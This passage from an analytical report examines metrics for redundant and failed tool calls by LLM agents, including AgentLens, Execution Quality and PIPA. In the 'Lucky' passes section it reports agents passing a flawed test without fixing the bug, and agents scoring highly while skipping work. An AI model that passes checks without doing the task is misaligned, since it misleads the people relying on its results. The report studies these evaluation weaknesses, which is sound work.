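Run B has ten calls, which form 45 pairs. Three of those pairs match (calls 1 and 10, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7), so the rate is 3/45, or 6.7%. If the wrong path in call 2 closely resembled the right one, call 2 would also match calls 4 and 5, and the rate would rise to 5/45, or 11.1%. Run A's rate is 0%.

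Dividing by the number of pairs makes the rate depend heavily on the length of the run. If an agent makes every call exactly twice, half of its calls are repeats at any run length. But a run of $n$ calls then has $n/2$ matching pairs, so the rate is $1/(n-1)$, which is 11.1% for ten calls and 1.0% for a hundred. Loops raise the rate more than scattered repeats do, because five identical calls form ten matching pairs. Su and Wang limited runs to eight rounds, which reduces the problem in their comparisons, but the rate is a poor way to compare short runs with long ones.

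Ye and colleagues use a rule that also looks at the results. A call is a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, the arguments have a similarity of at least 0.8, and its result has a similarity of at least 0.9 to an earlier result. The two rules treat Run B differently:

| Call | What happened | Rule of Su and Wang | Rule of Ye and colleagues | Was it waste? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
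| 5 | Opened the receipt again | Flags it | Flags it | Yes |
| 7 | Repeated a query after a timeout | Flags it | Does not flag it | No |
| 8 | Searched the web in vain | Does not flag it | Does not flag it | Probably |
| 10 | Opened the claim again | Flags it | Flags it | Only if it was not a useful check |

Comparing results keeps call 7 from being flagged as redundant, because the first attempt returned a timeout and the second returned the policy. Call 10 is still flagged, and probably would be even if the employee had changed the amount in the meantime. If one amount changes in a claim with 200 different words and numbers, the two versions share 199 of the 201 that appear in either, a similarity of 0.99, even though the changed amount is the one thing the agent needs to know.

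Both rules miss call 8 because no other call resembles it. They also miss calls that retrieve a known fact by a different route, which seem to be common in coding. *TraceLite* (2026) compared the results of calls by GPT-5.6-Luna on SWE-bench Verified and found that 41.75% overlapped with at least one other result in the same run. In one run, two different commands returned identical lists of code changes. An overlapping result isn't necessarily redundant, since it can also contain a new line that matters.

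### Removable calls in GAIA runs

Judge models can look for waste that similarity rules miss. The 221 GAIA runs mentioned earlier came from two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and Ye and colleagues had a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, examine each call. The judge labelled a call removable if the agent could have dropped or merged it without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. It found at least one removable call in 183 runs (82.8%), with similar shares for the smaller model (85.7%) and the larger one (80.2%). Those 183 runs had 5.7 removable calls on average. The judge labelled 68.0% of all calls removable, which leaves two or three necessary calls in a typical run.

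Ye and colleagues group the problems into three types. Calls without new information include aimless searches, repeat checks of facts the agent has already established, and single operations split into several calls. Repeated calls closely match an earlier call and its result. In an evidence gap, the agent finds a useful clue but searches elsewhere instead of following it up. In one run, for example, the agent used all 20 of its allowed calls without answering, although a link to the table it needed had appeared in six of its search results. Only five of the calls advanced the task.

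| Form | Runs with this form (of 183) | Wrong answers among them | Correct answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls without new information | 166 (90.7%) | 42.2% | 96 runs |
| Repeated calls | 116 (63.4%) | 68.1% | 37 runs |
| Evidence gaps | 76 (41.5%) | 73.7% | 20 runs |

The last column follows from the other two. A run can show several forms, so the rows overlap.

The most frequent form is the least associated with wrong answers, partly because a form that occurs in nine out of ten of these runs can't have an error rate far from their average. That average must be between 38% and 48%, depending on how the 17 runs without this form ended. The high error rates of the two rarer forms are more informative, but they don't show that repetition causes errors, because hard questions can lead to both.

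Repetition can cause failure by using up the agent's calls. In a separate evaluation of the 9B model, 17.6% of runs ended in a loop of three or more near-duplicate calls. The model reached the limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of runs and got almost all of those wrong. In some of these runs, the agent was probably stuck before it began to loop, so more calls might not have helped.

#### How far to trust the judge

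The same judge later labelled 7,964 calls from further GAIA runs, some by the original 9B model and some by versions trained to use fewer calls. Given the question, the correct answer and the whole run, it wrote a one-line reason for each call, then classed the call as necessary or as one of five wasteful behaviours. It judged 61.0% of the original model's calls removable, close to the 68.0% in the first set of runs.

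Ye and colleagues checked these labels against their near-duplicate rule. The rule flagged 1,307 of the 7,964 calls, and the judge had labeled 99.8% of those removable. This agreement is reassuring for plain repeats, but the judge labeled many more calls removable than the rule flagged. The original model made about 4,090 of the calls, so the judge labeled roughly 2,490 of them removable. Even if every call the rule flagged had come from this model, almost half of its removable calls would be supported only by the judge's label.

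That opinion has several weaknesses. The judge formed it in hindsight, knew the correct answer, and belongs to the same model family as the agents. Comparing the judge with a fixed rule can't replace comparing it with human labels. When a run ends with a wrong answer or none, it is also unclear which chain of evidence must remain intact for a call to count as removable. The 68.0% figure includes such runs, so it probably overstates the waste in successful ones.

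Ye and colleagues provide more direct evidence for successful runs. They later trained the 9B model with a reward for using fewer calls. On 37 questions that both the original and the trained model answered correctly in all three attempts, the trained model used 57.5% fewer calls. Most of the original model's calls on these questions were therefore avoidable. These questions were probably among the easier ones, so a smaller share of calls may be avoidable on harder questions.

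The three correct runs mentioned earlier, which took 15, 3 and 7 calls on the same task, show where extra calls come from. The 15-call run found the relevant medical trial with its first call and opened the page with its second. Seven of the next nine calls searched for the same trial number again, and three later calls ran small programs to find the right field in a data file. The 7-call run came from a version of the model trained to spend more effort. Its four calls beyond the 3-call run all checked the trial number or the field. These checks did not change the answer, but they would have caught a mistake.

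### "Lucky" passes by coding agents

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) compare each run with other successful runs of the same task instead of asking a judge. They started with 2,614 runs by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, using eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these tasks, 47 had enough passing runs to build a reference, which left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

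The method, AgentLens, first assigns each step to a stage: exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, which means planning and bookkeeping. It then merges five passing runs into a graph. Steps that the runs have in common become a single path, and the path branches where they took different approaches. The run under evaluation is never part of its own reference. AgentLens gives it a quality score from 0 to 100:

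$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O$$

All six components range from 0 to 100:

- $C$, coverage, is the share of the best-matching reference path that the run also covers.
- $H$, coherence, is high if the run moves forward through the stages and low if it goes back or retries blindly.
- $S$ is the share of the reference's stages that the run matches at least once.
- $W$ compares the order of the stages.
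- $A$ measures how well the individual steps match the reference.
- $O$ is 100 if the run passed and 0 if it failed.

Coherence is the part that deals most directly with retries. With $F$ forward moves, $B$ backward moves and $r$ blind retries among $T$ transitions between steps, it is approximately

$$H = 100 \cdot \frac{F}{F+B}\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

A run that explores, edits and tests without going back scores 100. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries among its twelve transitions scores about 50. Reading another file during exploration counts as neither forward nor backward, so extra reading has little effect on the score.

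AgentLens labels a passing run "Ideal" if it scores at least 70, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and "Lucky" below 47. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 20.2% were Ideal, 69.1% Solid and 10.7% Lucky. The Lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The range was similar, from 0% to 21.4%, on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, so differences in which tasks the models solved don't fully explain the gap.

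#### What a Lucky run is

A run can score low without wasting calls. Sahoo and colleagues sort the 122 Lucky runs into five groups. In 42 runs, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked, wasting 19.6 steps on average. In another 5, it explored far too long. Only these two groups are clear cases of waste, and together they make up 4.1% of all passing runs.

In 41 other Lucky runs, the agent fixed only part of the problem but still passed the tests. In 19, it made a quick edit and never tested it. These 19 runs had no wasted steps and used 34,000 tokens on average, compared with 857,000 for the trial-and-error runs. A metric that rewards few calls would rank them highly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19, which helps explain why 18.7% of its passes were Lucky. The last 15 Lucky runs followed a valid approach that was not in the reference.

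In one of the runs with too much exploration, GPT-4.1 needed to change one line in Django, a web framework. It made the edit early, and the tests passed at step 43, but it then spent 57 more steps listing and reading the same directories. The run passed after using 100 steps and 2.62 million tokens.

Some Lucky runs are better evidence of a flawed test than of how the agent works. One task from the Requests library accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky runs. Its tests do not check the fix, because agents can pass without changing the program. GPT-5.3-Codex passed after only writing a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 passed after 34 steps without any edit.

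#### How much depends on the cutoff

The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study of 278 runs, in which a threshold of 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs. Sahoo and colleagues rounded this up and applied it to $q$, although the pilot used a different score, with other components and weights. Every passing run gets 10 points for having passed, so a passing run is Lucky if its other components add up to less than 37. The cutoff of 70 is a convention.

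Several checks give similar results. The Lucky share falls from 10.7% to 9.4% without the 15 runs that took a valid but unusual approach. It is 8.3% with newly built references that exclude all runs by the model under evaluation, and 9.2% if those references also exclude Lucky runs. None of these checks varies the cutoff. Most passing runs score between 50 and 75, so raising the cutoff to 55, for example, could make the Lucky share much larger. The differences between models are more informative than the exact 10.7%.

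#### Five kinds of waste

AgentLens also checks for five kinds of waste, excluding any pattern that already appears in the reference. The table gives the share of runs with each kind and the average number of steps it wasted in those runs.

| Kind of waste | Passing runs | Failing runs | Steps wasted, passing | Steps wasted, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops (falling back to earlier work) | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.5 | 12.2 |
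| Blind retries | 46.0% | 44.9% | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Redundant steps | 50.7% | 47.6% | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Cyclic patterns | 33.6% | 44.5% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Half of the passing runs contain redundant steps, a slightly higher share than among failing runs, but the difference could be due to chance. Cycles and unnecessary exploration (inspecting files outside the known solutions) are more common in failing runs. But unnecessary exploration is rare in both groups, so it can't explain many failures.

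Among passing runs, redundant steps occur in 57.2% of the best runs, labeled Ideal, but in 24.6% of Lucky ones. Ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough, which gives them more opportunities to repeat something. Whether a run contains any redundancy is therefore a poor measure of its quality, and the amount is more useful. Blind retries occur in 44.5% of Ideal runs and 39.3% of Lucky ones, but when they occur, they waste 2.7 steps in Ideal runs and 11.4 in Lucky ones.

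### Other evidence from coding logs

Failed coding runs also tend to be longer. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs had 12.6% to 82.5% more steps than successful ones. The agents used different models, so, as Rombaut (2026) points out in *Inside the Scaffold*, we can't tell whether the differences between agents come from the model or the harness. Task difficulty may also explain part of the difference in length between failed and successful runs.

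Necessary calls can also return useless text. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, read 100 runs by a leading coding agent and found waste in almost all of them. When the agent ran a set of tests, for example, the output listed every test that had passed along with the one that had failed. In one such step, 1,714 of 1,995 tokens were unnecessary. Having a cheaper model trim recent results during the run reduced input tokens by 39.9% to 59.7% and total cost by 21.1% to 35.9%, with no loss in performance. Counting redundant calls therefore misses the part of a run's cost that comes from tools returning too much text.

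The largest of these studies, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), covers 143,209 runs by 125 agents, each a different combination of model, harness and settings. It compares 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. The six measures compared include the number of actions, the share spent on exploration and the number of identical failed attempts in a row. In 58 pairs, the two agents differed clearly on at least three measures. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed this much in less than 1% of comparisons, so the differences between agents are not just random variation.

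The same study shows that additional calls do not necessarily repeat earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 actions per task at its lowest effort setting and 54.4 at its highest reported setting. About 13 of the 23 additional actions were for exploring and reading. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Badertdinov and Golubev also counted the actions after an agent's last edit or passing test, which they call the "unproductive tail", and this tail shrank by half an action. "Unproductive" is a little too strong, since a final review of the changes counts as part of the tail even though it could have caught a mistake.

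## The Execution Quality metric: averaging call success rate and call count

Execution Quality, which researchers at IBM proposed in May 2026, covers failed and redundant calls in a single figure. It rises with the share of successful calls and falls with the number of calls. It is part of MCP-Cosmos, a framework for testing whether agents use tools better if they simulate their calls before making them.

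### Agents that simulate their calls first

MCP-Cosmos takes its tasks from *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark that connects models to 28 live MCP servers with 250 tools. It has 104 tasks, whose instructions don't name the tools. In one task, the user wants a week-long hiking loop from Denver, with park alerts, campsites, weather and driving times. Software checks whether each call names a real tool, fits the schema and runs without an error. A judge model then scores the run on six dimensions, two each for task completion, tool selection and planning. There is no pass mark, so "task completion" here is a score from 0 to 100, not a share of solved tasks.

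The IBM researchers selected 24 of these tasks. Of these, 18 combine two servers and 6 combine three. Their baseline is ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and real calls. The other agents use a world model, which is a model that predicts what a call would return. They work in this order:

1. The planner, the model that controls the agent, proposes a call.
2. The world model makes up a plausible result, and the planner carries on as if a tool had returned it.
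3. The two repeat this until the plan is complete or they reach a limit.
4. The agent picks the best plan from the simulations.
5. The harness executes that plan on the real servers.
6. The agent writes its answer from the real results.

The published algorithm lets the agent revise the plan after a real call fails, but the researchers left this step out of the benchmark because it was too expensive.

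One kind of simulating agent, ReAct-Plan-Exec, applies the ReAct loop to simulated results. The other, SPIRAL-Exec, searches a tree of possible plans using the method in *SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, 2025). A planner adds a call to a promising branch, a simulator predicts its result, and a critic rates how sensible the step was. The rating changes the value of every earlier step on that branch, and these values determine where the search continues. In the paper's experiments, the search was limited to 50 iterations.

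The researchers tried three world models in MCP-Cosmos: gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Arctic-AWM-4B, a much smaller model from the software company Snowflake. "AWM" stands for Agent World Model, but according to Snowflake's *Agent World Model (AWM)*, the company trained the model to use tools, not to predict their results, so it had no specific training for its job in MCP-Cosmos. The "world" in its name refers to a set of 1,000 practice environments made of ordinary code and databases. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent World Model* that they chose code partly because language models that simulate environments hallucinate and are expensive to run.

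With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, ReAct scored 66.7 on task completion, and the best simulating agent scored 50.4. The researchers attribute ReAct's traditional strength to trial and error, since an agent that sees real errors can recover from them. But ReAct also made 29.78 calls per task, while the simulating agents made at most 7.91. The completion score doesn't account for this difference, so the researchers wanted a metric that would show whether a world model helps an agent choose its calls well, with little exploration.

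### The formula

Let $S_a$ be the call success rate of agent $a$ in percent and $c_a$ its average number of calls per task. Then

$$N_a = 100\cdot\frac{c_{\max}-c_a}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}, \qquad \text{EQ}_a = \frac{S_a+N_a}{2}$$

where $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest averages among the agents in the comparison. The agent with the fewest calls gets $N = 100$, and the agent with the most gets $N = 0$.

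This rescaling is called min-max normalisation. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes it as a common way to put different indicators on one scale and advises reversing an indicator if a lower value is better.

With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, ReAct made the most calls (7.04 per task), so its $N$ is 0. Its call success rate was 77.7%, and half of that is 38.9. SPIRAL with gpt-oss-120b as its world model made 2.42 calls, all successful. The lowest average in the group was 1.46, so

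$$N = 100\cdot\frac{7.04-2.42}{7.04-1.46} = 82.8, \qquad \text{EQ} = \frac{100+82.8}{2} = 91.4$$

The table shows all seven agents with this planner. Execution Quality is rounded to whole numbers.

| Agent | World model | Calls per task | Call success | Execution Quality | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 7.04 | 77.7% | 39 | 49,995 | 63.7 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec | gpt-oss-120b | 2.83 | 100% | 88 | 115,262 | 116.7 |
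| ReAct-Plan-Exec | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.67 | 100% | 89 | 82,825 | 91.5 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec | Arctic-AWM-4B | 2.25 | 100% | 93 | 114,786 | 277.6 |
| SPIRAL-Exec | gpt-oss-120b | 2.42 | 100% | 91 | 90,437 | 65.2 |
| SPIRAL-Exec | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 100% | 90 | 88,976 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL-Exec | Arctic-AWM-4B | 1.46 | 100% | 100 | 301,908 | 570.9 |

The tests of the metric below are recalculations from figures like these. The IBM researchers published only those of these results that the text attributes to them.

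### High scores for poor work

SPIRAL with Arctic-AWM-4B gets a perfect 100 on Execution Quality but has the lowest task completion of the seven agents, 29.1. The same pairing also scores 100 with Claude as the planner. The researchers attribute this second score to the low number of steps and say readers should also look at task completion and planning.

Some agents may have made too few calls. Contacting every server in a task once takes at least two calls for each of the 18 two-server tasks and three for each of the 6 three-server tasks, which is 54 calls in total, or 2.25 per task. SPIRAL with Arctic-AWM-4B averaged 1.46 calls per task. With Claude as the planner, all three SPIRAL agents averaged below 2.25, and one averaged 1.12. Unless some of the servers were unnecessary or the record is incomplete, these agents skipped part of the work. But $N$ keeps rising as the number of calls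 falls, even when an agent makes too few calls to do the task.

The formula also gives an Execution Quality of 50 to an agent that makes the fewest calls in the group but fails at all of them, because $S = 0$ and $N = 100$. ReAct scored below 50 with both planners.

Errors and retries don't explain most of ReAct's call volume, despite its low score. If the 77.7% success rate applies to all its calls together, ReAct made about 5.5 successful and 1.6 failed calls per task. Its successful calls alone were more than twice as many as SPIRAL made with gpt-oss-120b. With Claude as the planner, about 24.9 of ReAct's 29.78 calls succeeded. Some of the successful calls were probably redundant, and others may have found the evidence that made ReAct's answers better, but the averages don't show how many were of each kind.

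The researchers suggest that Claude issued many speculative calls in parallel, about 2.1 per round. Execution Quality counts these as if they were sequential, although parallel calls take fewer rounds. MCP-Bench, by Wang, Chang and colleagues, instead has its judge give credit for parallel calls.

### How the score depends on the other agents

The same runs can get a very different score in a different comparison. If the agents of both planners go into one group, the highest average is 29.78 calls and the lowest is 1.12. The gpt-oss-120b version of ReAct still has 7.04 calls and 77.7% call success, but now

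$$N = 100\cdot\frac{29.78-7.04}{29.78-1.12} = 79.3, \qquad \text{EQ} = \frac{77.7+79.3}{2} = 78.5$$

Its Execution Quality has doubled from 38.9 to 78.5 because another agent made more calls.

The IBM researchers acknowledge that scores from different experiments are not comparable. They regard this as "by design rather than a limitation", because the purpose is to compare world models against a baseline with the same planner. They don't recommend the metric as a general measure of agents. This is a fair answer to the problem with the pooled calculation, which mixes two planners, but someone still has to decide which agents belong in a single experiment.

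To see why this matters, consider when one agent scores higher than another. From the formula, agent 1 is ahead of agent 2 if

$$S_1 - S_2 > 100\cdot\frac{c_1-c_2}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}$$

One additional call per task therefore cancels out $100/(c_{\max}-c_{\min})$ percentage points of call success, which is 17.9 points with the gpt-oss-120b planner and only 3.5 in the pooled group. The trade-off between call success and call count depends on the gap between the agents that make the most and the fewest calls, even though the formula appears to weight both measures equally.

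Averaging call success rate and call count can reverse the order of two agents. MCP-Bench provides enough data to calculate Execution Quality for 20 models on tasks with several servers. GPT-5 had a call success rate of 98.7% and made 81.9 calls per task, while Amazon's Nova Micro had a rate of 84.0% and made 67.4 calls. Llama 3.1 8B made the most calls, at 173.6 per task.

| Comparison | Most calls | Fewest calls | GPT-5 | Nova Micro |
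|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 models | 173.6 | 18.0 | 78.8 | 76.1 |
| Without Llama 3.1 8B | 101.7 | 18.0 | 61.2 | 62.5 |

GPT-5 is ahead if the comparison includes Llama 3.1 8B and behind if it doesn't, although Llama's results don't affect how well the other two models use tools.

Decision theorists call this effect rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines it as a change in ranking after a modification that should be irrelevant, such as adding or removing an option. It can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on a third. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces the debate to Belton and Gear's 1983 demonstration and warns of the same problem on language model leaderboards, where a new entry can change the order of the existing ones.

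One method for treating outliers in the European Commission's guide is to replace an extreme value with the next highest. If an evaluator does this with Llama's 173.6 calls, the maximum drops to 101.7. Nova Micro is then ahead, as it would be if Llama were left out. The order of the two models therefore depends on whether the evaluator considers Llama an outlier.

A more reliable remedy is to fix the upper and lower bounds in advance. *PEJWAK* (2026), which presents a method for ranking options on several criteria, proves that under fixed bounds an option's score stays the same when other options are added or removed. When the bounds came from the current set of options, every removal in its test data changed at least one bound, though five of the removals did not reverse the order of any pair. So changing the group does not always alter the ranking, but nobody can rule out a change in ranking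 without checking.

In MCP-Cosmos, the order of agents with the same planner doesn't depend on which agents are compared. The simulating agents all have the same call success rate, so the formula ranks them by number of calls, and ReAct is last on both components. The distances between the scores do depend on the comparison group, which matters when MCP-Cosmos averages Execution Quality with other scores.

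Fixed bounds would also have to be specific to one harness. In MCP-Bench, gpt-oss-120b made 48.3 calls per task on tasks with several servers, and 91.9% succeeded. As the ReAct agent in MCP-Cosmos, the same model made 7.04 calls per task, and 77.7% succeeded. MCP-Cosmos uses a subset of the MCP-Bench tasks, but this probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference. The model made almost six calls per round in MCP-Bench, compared with about one in MCP-Cosmos. An upper bound of ten calls would be reasonable for MCP-Cosmos but too low to be useful for MCP-Bench.

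### Simulated calls and missing failures

Execution Quality counts only real calls. The agent that scored 100 with the gpt-oss-120b planner did most of its work in simulation, before the first real call. It used about 302,000 tokens and 571 seconds per task, while ReAct, which scored 38.9, used about 50,000 tokens and 64 seconds.

The time difference is partly due to hardware, because Arctic-AWM-4B ran on a 2021 MacBook and most of the other models ran in the cloud. Its tokens should also be much cheaper than the planner's because it is so small. But all six simulating agents, including those with a large world model, used at least 66% more tokens than ReAct with this planner.

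Simulation compares more favourably when Claude is the planner. SPIRAL with gpt-oss-120b as its world model used almost the same number of tokens as ReAct (about 99,000 per task) and took 88 seconds instead of 215. Simulating calls first could be worthwhile for an agent whose real calls are slow, costly or irreversible. Execution Quality includes neither tokens nor time, so an evaluator would have to report both to show this benefit.

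An earlier IBM metric does count the tokens and model calls used in simulation. Zhang and colleagues reported the success rate per 10,000 tokens and per call to a language model. If we use task completion as the success rate, ReAct with the Claude planner gets 6.7 points per 10,000 tokens, more than any of the simulating agents. SPIRAL with Arctic-AWM-4B gets 0.6. These ratios don't depend on the other agents in the comparison, but they can be high for an agent that rarely succeeds if it uses few tokens or calls.

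#### How many tasks each agent attempted

The token figures also raise a question about the data, because the number of tasks they imply differs between agents. Dividing the reported total number of tokens by the reported average per task gives 23 or 24 tasks for nine of the 14 agents, but between 8 and 11 for the other five, all of them versions of ReAct-Plan-Exec.

If these agents completed only some of the tasks, their averages may describe an easier or harder selection. The call counts partly support this possibility. With Claude as both planner and world model, ReAct-Plan-Exec averaged 6.91 calls, which fits 76 calls on 11 tasks but no whole number of calls on 24. With gpt-oss-120b in both roles, the agent's token log may be incomplete instead. The tokens imply 8 tasks, but the average of 2.83 calls per task fits 68 calls on 24 tasks and no whole number of calls on 8. The researchers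 do not explain the discrepancy. A fair comparison would use the tasks that all the agents attempted.

#### Why no simulated plan ever failed

Every simulating agent has a call success rate of exactly 100% with both planners, possibly because of how calls are recorded. When a real call fails, the published algorithm skips to the next call without adding the failed one to the execution record, so the record contains only successful calls. The researchers do not specify whether they calculated the success rate from this record or from a separate log. If they used this record, the rate would be 100% however many calls had failed.

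It is also possible that no call failed, but the absence of failures is somewhat suspicious. The agents made few real calls, yet the averages imply roughly 640 across the twelve simulating agents. If each call had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of no failures would be about 0.2%. On the same tasks, ReAct's calls failed 16% of the time with Claude and 22% with gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5, the best model in MCP-Bench, had a failure rate of 1.3% on tasks with several servers. A simulation gives the planner a chance to notice a bad argument, but a world model can't prevent a timeout on a real server.

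Three of the SPIRAL agents had slightly more rounds than calls. One, for example, had 30 rounds and 27 calls over its 24 tasks. The three extra rounds may have contained failed calls that the program did not record, or no calls at all.

Omitting a failed call from the record would affect both halves of Execution Quality, because it would raise the success rate and lower the call count.

### What the metric does to the overall ranking

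The researchers also calculate an overall score for each agent. The original version averages task completion, tool selection and planning. The new version adds Execution Quality as a fourth component. These are the results with Claude as the planner:

| Agent | World model | Task completion | Judge's efficiency score | Execution Quality | Original overall | New overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
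| ReAct | None | 66.7 | 30.4 | 41.9 | 56.6 | 52.9 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec | gpt-oss-120b | 50.1 | 31.9 | 89.5 | 52.1 | 61.5 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4 | 26.5 | 89.9 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec | Arctic-AWM-4B | 48.8 | 29.3 | 88.2 | 49.3 | 59.0 |
| SPIRAL-Exec | gpt-oss-120b | 39.5 | 25.0 | 98.6 | 38.7 | 53.7 |
| SPIRAL-Exec | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0 | 22.9 | 98.8 | 38.1 | 53.3 |
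| SPIRAL-Exec | Arctic-AWM-4B | 39.9 | 21.7 | 100.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 |

ReAct falls from first place to sixth. SPIRAL with gpt-oss-120b, which was almost 18 points behind ReAct, is now slightly ahead, although its task completion is 27 points lower. Execution Quality has a weight of one quarter, but it has a large influence on the ranking because the agents differ much more in it than in the other components.

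The result depends on the perfect success rates. If every agent had ReAct's call success rate of 83.7%, ReAct would be fourth, ahead of all three SPIRAL agents. With the published success rates, ReAct would also be fourth among the original seven if the researchers had added an agent that made 60 calls per task, even though ReAct's own runs would be the same.

The judge's efficiency score, which is part of planning, ranks the same runs differently. MCP-Bench instructs the judge to consider whether the agent avoids redundancy and uses parallel calls. The judge ranked ReAct second on efficiency, despite its 29.78 calls, and the agent with 1.12 calls last. Execution Quality ranks ReAct last and the agent with 1.12 calls first.

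It isn't clear whether the judge or Execution Quality is more accurate. The judge may have scored ReAct too high because its answers were better. In MCP-Bench, human reviewers rated their agreement with the judge's scores at an average of 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is only moderate. But the judge is given a summary of what each call did, while Execution Quality would give the same score to 30 useful calls and to one search repeated 30 times.

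### Execution Quality for Runs A and B

Suppose Runs A and B from the expense example come from the only two agents in the comparison. Run A has four calls and no failures, so $S$ and $N$ are both 100 and its Execution Quality is 100. Run B has ten calls, of which eight succeed. Its $S$ is 80, its $N$ is 0, and its Execution Quality is 40.

If a third agent needs 30 calls for the same claim, Run A stays at 100, but Run B's score almost doubles:

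$$N_B = 100\cdot\frac{30-10}{30-4} = 76.9, \qquad \text{EQ}_B = \frac{80+76.9}{2} = 78.5$$

When only two agents are compared, removing redundant calls can also lower an agent's score. Without calls 5, 8 and 10, which may be redundant, Run B's call success rate would drop to 71.4%. Run B would still have the most calls in the comparison, so $N$ would still be 0, and its Execution Quality would fall from 40 to 35.7.

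This applies to whichever agent makes the most calls. Its $N$ is already 0 and can't fall further, so additional successful calls only raise its success rate. In MCP-Cosmos, ReAct makes the most calls with both planners. If the gpt-oss-120b version had made ten more successful but pointless calls per task, its call success rate would have been about 91%, and its Execution Quality would have risen from 38.9 to about 45.

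### PIPA's tool-efficiency formula

An older metric avoids comparing agents with each other. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *PIPA*, evaluate agents that plan trips or handle customer requests. They score five aspects of an agent's behaviour, such as whether its reasoning fits the user's request and whether it completes the task. For tool efficiency, they use the total number of calls $C_T$ and the number of failed calls $C_F$:

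$$\text{PIPA}_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{C_T-C_F}{C_T+C_F}$$

Run A scores 4/4, or 1. Run B scores (10 − 2)/(10 + 2), or 0.67. Adding a third agent to the comparison doesn't change these scores. For example, ReAct with the gpt-oss-120b planner scores 0.64 whether or not the group includes the Claude agents.

Kim and colleagues intended the formula to reward agents for making fewer calls as well as fewer errors. It doesn't do this. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $C_T$ gives

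$$\text{PIPA}_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

where $s$ is the call success rate as a fraction. The total number of calls has disappeared. A run with 20 calls and 4 failures gets the same 0.67 as Run B with 10 calls and 2 failures. The formula therefore ranks runs exactly as the call success rate does, only on a different scale. Redundant calls raise this score too: without calls 5, 8 and 10, Run B would get only 5/9, or 0.56.

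Tool efficiency in this sense is also a poor indicator of whether the agent succeeds. Kim and colleagues tested nine models on a set of travel-planning tasks. The models' tool-efficiency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.99, but none completed more than about 1% of the tasks.

Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to compare conversations from different agents and choose the more satisfactory one. In one part of the study, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large had each completed 26% of the airline tasks. Participants preferred GPT-4o mini, which had the higher average over all five PIPA scores but slightly lower tool efficiency (0.92, compared with 0.96 for Mistral Large). The study is evidence that people care about more than task completion, but it doesn't show that they care about tool efficiency, which they would notice mainly through delays and mistakes.

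### Multiplying the components or requiring success

Some of the problems with Execution Quality come from averaging, which lets a high value on one component make up for a very low value on the other. Multiplying the two components instead, as $S \times N / 100$, prevents this, so an agent whose calls all fail scores 0 rather than 50.

But a product makes the dependence on the group worse. The agent with the most calls always has $N = 0$, so its product is 0 even if all its calls were successful and useful. When the third agent joins the comparison between Run A and Run B, Run B's score would rise from 0 to 61.5 with a product, but only from 40 to 78.5 with the average. A product also leaves the perfect score of SPIRAL with Arctic-AWM-4B unchanged, because both components are 100.

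A success gate would deal with that case by giving a failed task zero, however few calls the agent used, so an agent couldn't gain by giving up early. Runs A and B would keep their scores because both submitted the right amount. In MCP-Bench, the gate would need a cutoff because the judge gives completion a score rather than a pass or fail. A simple alternative is to multiply Execution Quality by task completion. With the gpt-oss-120b planner, the agent that scored 100 would then score 29.1.

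With the Claude planner, the three versions of ReAct-Plan-Exec would lead with scores of 43 to 45, and SPIRAL with Arctic-AWM-4B would drop from first place to fifth, with 39.9. ReAct would still be last, with 27.9, despite having by far the highest task completion. Its $N$ is still 0 because it made the most calls in the group. Even with success taken into account, the metric therefore still needs a fixed standard, such as an estimate of how many calls each task requires.

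Evaluators can also calculate efficiency only for successful runs, as *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does for its call metric. This keeps early failures from looking efficient, but each agent is then scored on a different set of tasks. An agent that solves only the easiest tasks will tend to need few calls, while a better agent's average includes harder tasks. For direct comparisons between models, *Beyond Task Success* therefore uses only the tasks on which every model has a successful run. Fewer tasks qualify when the comparison includes more agents or a very weak one.

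## Counting excess calls against a reference

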